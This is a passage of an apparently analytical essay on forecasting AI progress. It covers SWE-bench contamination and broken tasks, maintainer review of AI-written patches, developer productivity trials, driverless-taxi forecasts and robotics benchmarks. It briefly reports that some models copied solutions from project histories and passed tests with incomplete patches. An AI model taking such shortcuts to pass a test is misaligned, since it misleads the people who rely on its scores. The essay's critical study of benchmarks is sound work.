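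If no system could solve those 82 problems, the highest attainable score would be about 84%. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% would then be a rise from 90% to 97% of the maximum, which multiplies the odds of success by 3.5. The uncorrected scores give a factor of only 1.4. Much of the apparent slowdown could therefore have come from the test.

Claude Mythos Preview scored above the ceiling, however. At 93.9%, it failed only about 30 problems, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have guessed what the tests checked for, or it may have seen the answers in training. OpenAI found evidence of such exposure in other models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them mentioned a parameter that the tests required and that appeared in later release notes. OpenAI also got models from three companies, including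 its own, to reproduce details of problems or their solutions from memory.

OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it in training. OpenAI had a competitive interest in retiring a test on which Anthropic's models had usually led, but it published examples that others can check. Anthropic disputes that memorisation explains its own gains. According to *Section 6*, a summary of the Mythos Preview report, the SWE-bench results held up however strictly Anthropic filtered out possibly memorised answers. This is Anthropic's own analysis, and it doesn't establish how much of the last 13 points reflects better programming.

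One commenter on the Mythos report converted SWE-bench scores into time horizons. He got 6 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 80.8%, and 34 hours for Mythos Preview. He had never published the method because nobody knew at what score the benchmark saturated.

According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. Scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a similar audit of this benchmark. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed them and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers classed 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

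Two other checks found problems. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audits the whole set and judges 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

A forecaster can't correct the trend by subtracting 30% from each score, because some flaws raise scores. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. The system that scored 80.3% failed only 144 tasks, so it passed at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers called broken. But even if all 249 had gone from fail to pass, they would account for only 34 of the 57 points gained, so at least 23 points came from tasks that the engineers had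 not called broken. Copied solutions could explain some of those points, but the audit is consistent with a large real improvement.

### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

A system can also pass every test with an incorrect patch (a proposed change to the code). One earlier study reviewed in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) found that 7.8% of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified were incorrect, on average across three systems. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a way to write stricter tests that target plausible but faulty fixes and code the original tests never ran. These tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed, or about 20%. The true share of incorrect patches may be lower, because stricter tests can also reject valid solutions. *SWE-ABS* reports revising or removing new tests for 53 of the 500 problems because they were tied to one particular solution.

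Even a patch that works may not be good enough to use. In open-source projects, maintainers decide which changes to merge into the official code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

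The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, to allow for reviewers' differing judgements. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores.

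The reviewers rejected patches for poor code quality, for breaking other code, and sometimes for failing to fix the problem. METR doesn't treat these rejections as a fixed limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally get comments and revise the patch. Better instructions might also have solved many of the quality problems.

METR's study is good evidence of a gap between scores and acceptance, but weak evidence that the gap is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the scores did, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that had set records, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study also includes no models from 2026.

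### Field studies of programmers

A randomised trial can show whether AI saves programmers time on real work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks they intended to do anyway, each taking about two hours. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task.

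Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted a reduction of almost 40%. The result applies to experienced developers working on large, mature projects with early-2025 tools, but it also shows how unreliable programmers' own estimates of the benefit can be.

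METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial and 4% less for the 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero (METR, 2026). METR thinks the true savings are likely to be larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. A participant in the first trial describes doing the same in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, so the original result may also understate the benefit of AI.

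*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers. Under assumptions chosen to favour AI, it estimated a speedup of about 20%, compared with about 6% in METR's data as a whole. The trial therefore suggests that AI's effect had improved since early 2025, but it can't show by how much.

Studies of working companies avoid this problem, but they lack random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review.

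Pull requests per active developer roughly doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with the output of other developers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. Two other statistical methods gave initial gains of only about 14% and 18%, and the 18% gain could have been due to chance. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

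The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gain was 44% in projects started since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. This difference may help explain why METR's developers, who worked on old and large projects, saw no benefit in early 2025. The company encouraged the use of AI tools and did not limit spending on them, so He and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

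*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, through to finished software. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

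| Measure of output | Multiple after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

A study would have found a revolution in programming if it counted lines of code, but only a moderate improvement if it counted releases. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had increased since mid-2025, most sharply in two of the marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them.

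### Why finished software lags behind code

Review is one of the main bottlenecks. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with written human comments fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

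Demirer and colleagues describe such bottlenecks with a standard economic model in which output depends on both AI-produced code and human effort. Its key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which means that extra code is of little use without more human effort. With equal weights on the two inputs, the model for a single stage of production is:

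output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Code and human effort both start at 1. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even with unlimited code, output rises by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, not estimated, but the example shows why another large improvement in writing code might barely change the number of releases. The 26% limit holds only while people have to do the other part of the work.

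Benchmark problems also leave out much of what makes programming slow. Becker and colleagues note that test tasks are typically self-contained and need little prior knowledge of a project. An experienced maintainer knows why the code is written the way it is, which unwritten rules a change must follow, and what users will complain about. SWE-bench problems have clear end points and short reference solutions, which changed about 17 lines on average in METR's maintainer study.

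### Evidence for larger gains

AI companies report larger effects on their own work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that Anthropic's staff rated their own productivity gains as large and that each engineer merged more pull requests per day. OpenAI also reports rising success rates for agents on its internal research tasks. All of these figures come from the companies themselves. METR's first trial is a reason to distrust the staff's self-assessments in particular, and pull request counts measure activity more than finished work.

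Some outside evidence also suggests that the field studies could soon underestimate AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written by the end, yet the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. The gain also grew with experience. Output was about 1.5 times its earlier level after three months of use and twice that earlier level after nine, so a short trial would have missed most of the gain.

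Other data are less reassuring about quality. *Vibe Coding* cites the analytics company Faros AI, whose figures for 22,000 developers show review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request growing several times faster than individual output. Faros sells tools for monitoring such problems, so its figures also need independent confirmation.

Adoption also varies widely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI and found traces of AI authorship in 17% of pull requests by the end of its study period. This figure is a minimum, because AI-written code often leaves no trace, but it is far below 90%. A forecast based on the heaviest users will be too high for everyone else, at least at first.

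### From a score to a forecast of use

Forecasters should extrapolate the quantity they want to predict. For software output, that means merged changes or releases rather than SWE-bench scores. Data on merged changes and releases are noisy and cover short periods, so forecasters will often have to start from a benchmark trend and adjust downward.

Suppose the best system is likely to score 80% on a sound benchmark of software repairs next year. METR's study suggests that maintainers would accept about half of the passing patches without revision, so the forecast for usable patches is about 40%. We can also express this gap as a delay. Going from 40% to 80% raises the odds sixfold, and the odds on SWE-bench Verified rose about fivefold a year between August 2024 and the end of 2025. If the odds of acceptance rise at that pace, the share of usable patches would reach 80% a little over a year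 after the test score does.

Forecasting finished software from the amount of code written requires a larger discount. In Demirer and colleagues' data, releases rose about a quarter as much as commits on a logarithmic scale. If that ratio held, another doubling of commits would raise releases by about 19%. The ratio could fall if review stays a bottleneck, as the economic model implies, or rise if companies trust AI to do more of it. A one-year forecast can reasonably stay close to the measured ratio, but a five-year forecast needs a much wider range.

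The discount also depends on whose work the forecast concerns. A new company with modern code and a large budget for AI tools resembles the best case in He and colleagues' study, while a bank with decades-old software may see little gain at first. Repeating METR's maintainer study with models from 2026 would help narrow these ranges by showing whether acceptance has kept up with the rise from 81% to 94%.

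## Driving: what was predicted and what happened

Forecasts of driverless cars have been too optimistic for decades, whereas forecasts of AI benchmark scores have mostly been too low. At the 1939 World's Fair, General Motors promised autonomous vehicles by 1960, and it promised them again at the 1964 fair. *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2022), takes both examples from Peter Norton's book *Autonorama*.

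Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers. The largest service, Waymo, belongs mostly to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and operates in 15 American cities, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). The service arrived later and in a more limited form than the industry had announced.

### The dates that companies announced

In 2017, Brooks copied a list of forecasts by car and technology executives from a website about driverless cars. By January 2022, 17 of the 23 forecasts had come due and none had come true. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) counts 20 forecasts, 18 of them due, and still finds no successes. The table shows one forecast from his list and three later ones by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk.

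| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Audi: full autonomy by 2017 | Did not happen |
| Tesla, April 2019: one million driverless taxis by the end of 2020 | None by the end of 2020, or a year later |
| Tesla, 2025: taxi service in six more cities by the end of the year | None of the six |
| Tesla, October 2025: 500 taxis in Austin by the end of the year | Reduced a month later to doubling a fleet of about 30 |

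Brooks compiled his list before most of the dates had passed, so he could not have picked the forecasts for having failed. But the misses are not independent, because the companies relied on similar technology and watched one another's announcements. Brooks also does not count a car as driverless if remote staff help it, and a more lenient judge might credit a few of the forecasts as late successes. Still, some of the dates had passed seven years earlier, so the errors were large as well as frequent.

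### Brooks's own predictions

Brooks published his own dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every January since. Most give the earliest year in which something could happen.

| Prediction | No earlier than | Brooks's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Correct |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Unlikely to happen sooner |
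| Driverless taxis in a major US city that pick up and drop off anywhere | 2032 | Waymo appeared to offer this by the start of 2025, but with human help |
| A freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | 2021 | Technically correct, but too optimistic |

How well Brooks did depends largely on the third prediction. On a plain reading, he was about eight years too pessimistic. He disagrees because Waymo's cars can call on remote staff when they get stuck. He set this condition before Waymo succeeded, writing in January 2019 that "driverless" ruled out a human operating the car remotely. But he acknowledges that Waymo's staff give the car high-level instructions and do not steer it in real time, so his 2019 rule doesn't clearly settle the case.

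Brooks wrote that cars were believed to need remote help every few miles. Data from California's regulator suggest they need it much less often. According to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Waymo reported 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the state in the third quarter of 2026. That is about one every 200 miles, or four per hundred rides. The figure may leave out help given while a car was moving.

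"No earlier than" predictions also give an earliest date but no latest date. Someone who predicted "no earlier than 2100" for everything would have a perfect record until one of the events happened. Brooks recognises part of this problem. He had predicted that reserved lanes would take a while, but nobody was working on them, so he asked whether he deserved credit and marked himself as too optimistic.

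Overall, he thinks his predictions held up well but were slightly too optimistic. On topics other than driving, he writes in his 2026 post that he nearly made a wrong prediction about when the price of Bitcoin would fall to $200. He was also surprised that total launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by 38% a year for eight years, a rate he considers very high for a complex technology.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

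A driverless car can perform almost perfectly in demonstrations and still be far from ready. Human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Waymo's average ride in California is 4.25 miles, so a human driver would complete about 62,000 such rides for each injury crash. To match this, a driverless car has to avoid an injury crash on more than 99.998% of rides.

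Suppose a prototype makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles. A journalist who takes ten rides has about a 96% chance of seeing none. A service that provides 500,000 such rides a week would make more than 2,000 dangerous mistakes a week. Only some would injure anyone, but regulators probably wouldn't accept that many. To improve from one mistake every 1,000 miles to one every 265,000, the distance between mistakes has to double about eight times.

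The later doublings are harder because the remaining mistakes come from rare situations. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual situation, a car meets each kind once every 10 million miles, and it fails in each kind until engineers have seen the situation and fixed the problem. At first the car fails about once every 10,000 miles. After a million miles of testing, the engineers have seen only about a tenth of the situations, and the car still fails about once every 11,000 miles. After 10 million miles of testing it fails about once every 27,000 miles, and after 30 million about once every 200,000. Real driving is harder than this example because some situations are much rarer than others and nobody has a complete list.

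The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they aren't prepared for as the service expands to more cities. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Waiting cars blocked intersections, and Waymo paused the service. An average failure rate per mile is a poor measure of the risk of such an event, in which hundreds of cars may need help at once.

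A developer also has to show that a low failure rate is real. If a fleet drives N miles without a particular kind of crash, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/N per mile. The table applies this rule to Waymo's current pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, using a round figure of one death per 100 million miles for American roads.

| Rate to demonstrate | Miles needed without such a crash | Time at Waymo's pace |
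|---|---|---|
| Human rate of injury crashes | 0.8 million | A day and a half |
| A tenth of that rate | 8 million | Two weeks |
| One death per 100 million miles | 300 million | 18 months |
| A tenth of that rate | 3 billion | 15 years |

Each tenfold improvement takes ten times as much driving to demonstrate. A company with a fleet a hundredth of the size would need 150 days for the first row and 150 years for the third. Any crash during the test raises the number of miles required, and a major software change makes the earlier miles weaker evidence about the current system.

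Waymo now has enough miles to support strong claims about injuries. Over 271 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, it had about 180 injury crashes (0.67 per million miles). At the human rate there would have been about 1,020. Waymo says its rate of serious crashes was 95% lower than that of human drivers. El Español reports 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections for Waymo, against an expected 404 for human drivers. Chance cannot explain gaps of this size. But the analysis is Waymo's own, covers only five metropolitan areas, and depends on estimates of how often people crash on the same streets.

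### How METR measured Tesla's progress

METR's figure of about 0.6 doublings a year for Tesla's driver-assistance software comes from the average distance between disengagements, the moments when the human driver takes over.

The data come from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines owner surveys with records from two independent apps. METR dropped software versions with few recorded miles and gave city and highway driving equal weight. It converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. An hour of driving without a disengagement counts as success on a one-hour task.

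Suppose a version drives 100 miles between disengagements on average, half in the city and half on the highway. The city miles take 100 minutes and the highway miles take 50, so the average time between disengagements is 150 minutes. If the chance of a disengagement is the same in every minute, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/150). That chance falls to 50% at 150 × ln 2, or about 104 minutes, which is the version's time horizon.

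The assumed speeds and the factor of ln 2 affect the length of the horizon but not how fast it grows, since they multiply every version's result by the same amount. Data quality matters more. METR notes that people may use the software only in conditions they know it can handle, which would make the horizons too long. This could also distort the trend, because if owners try better versions on harder roads, the distance between disengagements will rise more slowly than the software improves. Drivers also take over for different reasons, and a disengagement by an impatient driver counts the same as one that prevents a crash.

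A bigger problem, according to METR, is that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but does not publish the data needed for the same calculation. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR is unsure how to interpret this. The figure of 0.6 doublings a year therefore describes only Tesla's product, as reported by some of its customers. At that pace, the eight doublings in the prototype example would take more than 13 years.

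The two companies also disagree about whether Tesla's approach can succeed. Waymo calls the idea of developing a driver-assistance system into a fully driverless one a "false summit" (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). Waymo is a competitor, and the METR trend can't settle the question, because steady improvement so far fits either view. Tesla was still well behind at the end of 2025. Its paid service in Austin kept a safety monitor in the front passenger seat, and Tesla had reported at least seven accidents by October with a fleet of about 30 cars, according to Brooks.

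### Waymo's growth, and the slow summer of 2026

Waymo's paid rides have grown quickly, from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000, as Oh reports in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* gives the weekly figure for April 2025.

| Date | Paid rides a week | Doubling time since the previous row |
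|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | Under 5 months |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 11 months |

A tenfold rise in 22 months means growth of about 3.5 times a year, far above the 38% a year that surprised Brooks, though from a small base. Waymo also kept its promises about new cities better than most of the industry had. At the end of 2025 it operated in five American cities and planned to add Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando during 2026. It had opened in all five new cities by March. Denver, San Diego and Tampa followed in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

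The number of rides has not grown as fast as the number of cities. In November 2026, InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending* still put the total at "over 500,000" a week. If rides had continued to double every 11 months, the total would have been about 830,000 by then. The company's wording is consistent with that figure, but a company that had passed 800,000 would probably say so.

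California's data show that Waymo provided 1,528,823 rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. This was a record, 50% above September 2025 but 8% above the previous weekly peak in April. Hubbard calculates that rides fell to about 315,000 a week in June and 288,000 in July and August. The dip coincided with a pause of more than two months in freeway driving, which ended in late July. A forecaster would have expected further decline from the summer trend alone, or growth of 24% a month from the jump between August and September alone.

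### Capability, permission, fleet size and demand

Several different limits could slow the growth of rides, and a forecast should depend on which one matters most at the time.

In November 2026, a gap in capability led a regulator to restrict where Waymo's cars could drive. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get around police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling their repeated entry into active construction zones an immediate threat to public safety. СЕГА's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market, with no stated end date. A forecaster could not have predicted this from the safety averages up to June or from the trend in rides.

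Permission to operate can also expand suddenly. In August 2026, another California regulator approved Waymo's expansion across the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego. The number of census tracts the company reports on more than tripled, from 1,796 to 6,298. Waymo said it would expand gradually, so the approval increased its permitted service much more than its actual service.

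Fleet size is easier to forecast. UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*, citing the news outlet Semafor, reports that Waymo has about 4,000 vehicles and plans to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. At 500,000 rides a week, each vehicle averages about 125. If that rate held, 20,000 vehicles would provide 2.5 million rides a week. Waymo would also need more depots, chargers and remote staff.

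Expansion is also expensive. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several smaller businesses had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October, so a lack of money is unlikely to stop its next stage of growth, but continued losses could make investors less willing to fund the one after that. Brooks expects profitability to depend on how often the cars need human help. In the California data, that help increases with miles driven, including miles without a passenger.

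In 2024, demand clearly exceeded supply. More than 150,000 people were on the waiting list in Los Angeles alone, according to Fortune (2024). It is less clear whether demand still exceeds supply in California. From the second quarter of 2026 to the third, Waymo's miles there rose 18% while rides fell 3%, and the share of miles without a rider rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo may have been moving cars into new areas, or that the freeway pause had left cars in the wrong places. If the fleet did outgrow demand, more vehicles will add fewer rides than the figure of 125 per vehicle implies. A fall in the share of empty miles over the next few quarters would make the other two explanations more likely.

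### Forecasts for 2027 and 2030

The LEAP panel has forecast what share of American ride-hailing trips will use vehicles at Level 4 or above on the industry's scale of automation. A Level 4 vehicle can drive without a human ready to take over, but only in certain areas or conditions. The share was 0.27% in the last quarter of 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected 7.3% in 2027. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel's research, expected 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030.

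Mayland first checked how the question would resolve, including whether the definition of Level 4 might change and whether other companies would report their rides as openly as Waymo. He then looked at Waymo's figures and a Goldman Sachs analysis, and estimated that the share would double every year. At that rate, it would grow from 0.27% to 2.2% in three years and 17.3% in six. To reach the experts' median, the share would have to triple every year.

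He also imagined that his forecast had failed and asked why. It might be too low if regulators were permissive and Tesla turned its existing cars into driverless taxis through a software update, or too high if an accident provoked a backlash, since one year without growth makes a large difference to an exponential forecast. He thinks the experts gave too little weight to factories, funding and city-by-city regulation. In his view, AI capabilities accumulate faster than the world puts them to use.

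Waymo's ride figures allow a rough check. Interpolating between May 2024 and April 2025 gives about 120,000 rides a week in late 2024. If that was 0.27% of the market, the whole market was about 45 million rides a week, and 500,000 rides would now be about 1.1%. Doubling every year would bring the share to almost exactly that level at the end of 2026. The experts' path would have reached 2.4%, or more than a million rides a week. This estimate ignores market growth and Waymo's small competitors.

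The fleet plans support a similar conclusion for 2027. At 125 rides per vehicle, a 7.3% share would require about 26,000 vehicles, more than Waymo plans to have even at the end of that year. A 2.2% share would require about 8,000, the target for the end of 2026. If Waymo meets both year-end targets and its fleet grows steadily in between, it will average 14,000 vehicles during 2027, enough for about 4% of trips. The outcome is therefore likely to fall between the two forecasts, and the industry's history of missed targets is a reason to expect it nearer to Mayland's.

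### Wrong about the technology, or only about the dates?

Driverless taxis provide half a million rides a week, which is strong evidence that they can work. The executives who promised them gave dates that were too early, usually by several years.

Many of the promises, however, were about a different product. Brooks says that "self-driving car" originally meant a family car that would take its owner anywhere without help. Waymo's cars serve limited areas and rely on remote staff, and Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Waymo's success doesn't show whether the private version will arrive in a few years or needs technology that nobody has developed yet.

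Being right about the direction is also a low standard. General Motors predicted driverless cars in 1939, and they eventually appeared, but anyone who had planned around its date of 1960 would have lost money. Even if Waymo has 20,000 vehicles at the end of 2027 and doubles its fleet every year after that, it will not have a million until 2033, almost 13 years after Musk's date for Tesla.

The missed dates can also make a forecaster too pessimistic. Someone who concluded from them in early 2024 that driverless taxis would remain an experiment would not have predicted the tenfold rise in rides over the next two years. For forecasts of a year or two, the number of rides and the size of the fleet are better starting points than the companies' announcements or their history of missed dates.

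## Why some domains improve faster than others

Coding and competition mathematics have improved much faster than driving. Researchers have proposed at least five causes for such differences: how easily a computer can check the answers, how much training data exists, how much harm an error does, whether the task involves physical contact with the world, and how much developers invest. Nearly all of these favour coding, so it is hard to tell from coding alone which matters most. Robotics is more informative because only some of them favour it. It attracts investment, and many of its errors are harmless, but data are scarce and every task is physical.

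### What robots could do in 2026

Much current robotics research aims at general manipulation, in which one trained model handles many kinds of objects and tasks. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such models on 18 tasks with real two-armed robots. The best, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 23 of 180 trials, or 12.8%. It stacked bowls in six of ten attempts but never inserted a charger.

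Expert human operators, each with more than 1,500 hours of practice, succeeded every time when they controlled the robots remotely. The arms and grippers were therefore good enough for the tasks, and the models fell short in perception and control.

Small changes in the surroundings can also make a model fail. In *RoboDojo*'s simulated tasks, the best of 30 models succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 76% for human operators. On the tasks that tested this weakness, that model's score, which includes partial credit, fell from 22 to 1.6 out of 100 when the backgrounds, lighting and clutter varied. *X2Real* (2026), another simulated benchmark, reports a smaller drop for a model built by the benchmark's own developers, from 53.9% success in familiar conditions to 34.3% in unfamiliar ones.

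The most recent result comes from a November press release by the company LiberAI (2026), which reported that its model succeeded in 36% of 600 trials on 60 tasks for which it had seen no robot demonstrations. The rate was 63.5% for picking things up and putting them down, 34% for other manipulation, and 10.5% for hard or long tasks. A forecaster can't treat the difference between 12.8% in July and 36% in November as a trend, because the tasks, robots and testers all differed.

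Robots are also slow. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) timed four models as they moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries between bins. The best took about seven times as long per item as a person operating the same robot. The paper also surveyed 13 recent robotics papers, which typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition and never gave confidence intervals. Five successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 81%, so many published improvements could be luck.

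Yet progress in robotics has surprised at least one specialist. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges, such as spreading peanut butter and opening a door with a key. He expected the hardest to take a year to 18 months. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 in about three months, and Holson cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. Rivière and Denain (2026) add in *Where Autonomy Works* that the robot averaged only about 52% reliability on these challenges, and that the company had trained it for the specific tasks.

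### Cheap automatic checking

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task many times and adjusts itself towards whatever earned a reward. The method needs something to score each attempt. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argued in 2025 that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily its solutions can be verified. He lists five conditions:

- people agree on what a good solution is;
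- checking one takes seconds;
- many can be checked at once;
- the check closely tracks real quality;
- solutions can be ranked from worse to better.

Wei predicted that within a few years AI would solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions. FrontierMath supports his view. A computer can check its answers, and AI systems went from solving few of its hardest problems to nearly all of them in little over a year. METR's tests also support his view, since systems that could finish a week's worth of checkable work produced no useful designs for new evaluations, which are harder to check.

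The open problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* are evidence against Wei's claim. A computer can check every proof, but the best system solved only 3% of the problems. One possible reason is that a system can't learn from a checker when all its attempts fail, because they all get the same score. The claim also covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", so a defender can exempt any failure by saying that the task isn't possible yet. A more useful version for forecasting is that, among tasks systems already complete occasionally, they should improve fastest at the ones that are easy to check.

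Robots meet some of these conditions. When a robot stacks bowls, anyone can see whether it succeeded, but each attempt is slow and someone has to reset the bowls afterward. A robot that makes one attempt a minute makes 1,440 a day, while a thousand copies of a program, each making one attempt a second, make about 86 million. Wei thinks this difference in iteration speed is why AI has progressed so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

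### Data and simulation

Neural networks learn from examples, so domains with many examples should improve sooner. Programmers have already published enormous amounts of code, but people have to create most of the examples for robots by operating a robot remotely, often hundreds of times per task.

Holson says that each step towards generality, such as coping with a different table or sock, seems to take ten times as much data. Physical Intelligence used less than nine hours of task-specific data for most of his challenges. If nine hours are enough for one setting, two further steps at that rate would take 900 hours, or more than five months of full-time work for one operator.

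The type of data matters as well as the amount. LiberAI reports that training on 10,000 hours of recordings from sensor gloves produced a better model than training on 2 million hours of web video. A video shows a hand opening a drawer but doesn't record how the fingers moved. If other groups confirm this result, a forecaster should count only the data that record actions, which are far scarcer than video.

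Driving is evidence that data is not the main reason some domains improve faster than others. Waymo's cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles, but most were routine, and the remaining failures come from rare situations. More data helps most when it includes cases the system gets wrong.

Simulation can replace real data if the simulator is accurate. A chess program is a perfect simulator of chess, and a virtual computer behaves like a real one. Chen and colleagues note that robot simulators leave out some of the physics of contact, as well as sensor and motor errors, so a skill learned in simulation may fail on a real robot.

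The shortage of robot data could also ease. In one of LiberAI's experiments, a quarter of the robot demonstrations plus a full set of glove recordings gave slightly better results than all the robot demonstrations alone. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that Physical Intelligence's newer model, π0.7, folded T-shirts successfully in 80% of attempts on a type of robot for which it had no folding data. The company says this matched experienced human operators on their first try with that robot.

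It is harder to tell how well π0.7 handles new tasks. The model loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer after step-by-step coaching, and Physical Intelligence presented this as a new combination of known skills. But the training data included a robot arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside. The company concedes that its dataset is so large that it can hardly determine which tasks are truly new.

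### The cost of an error

Where errors do serious damage, AI may improve and be adopted more slowly. Developers can't let a system learn by failing in real use, and customers wait for a much higher success rate before they adopt it. AI products could therefore reach the market years apart in two domains with the same 50% time horizon.

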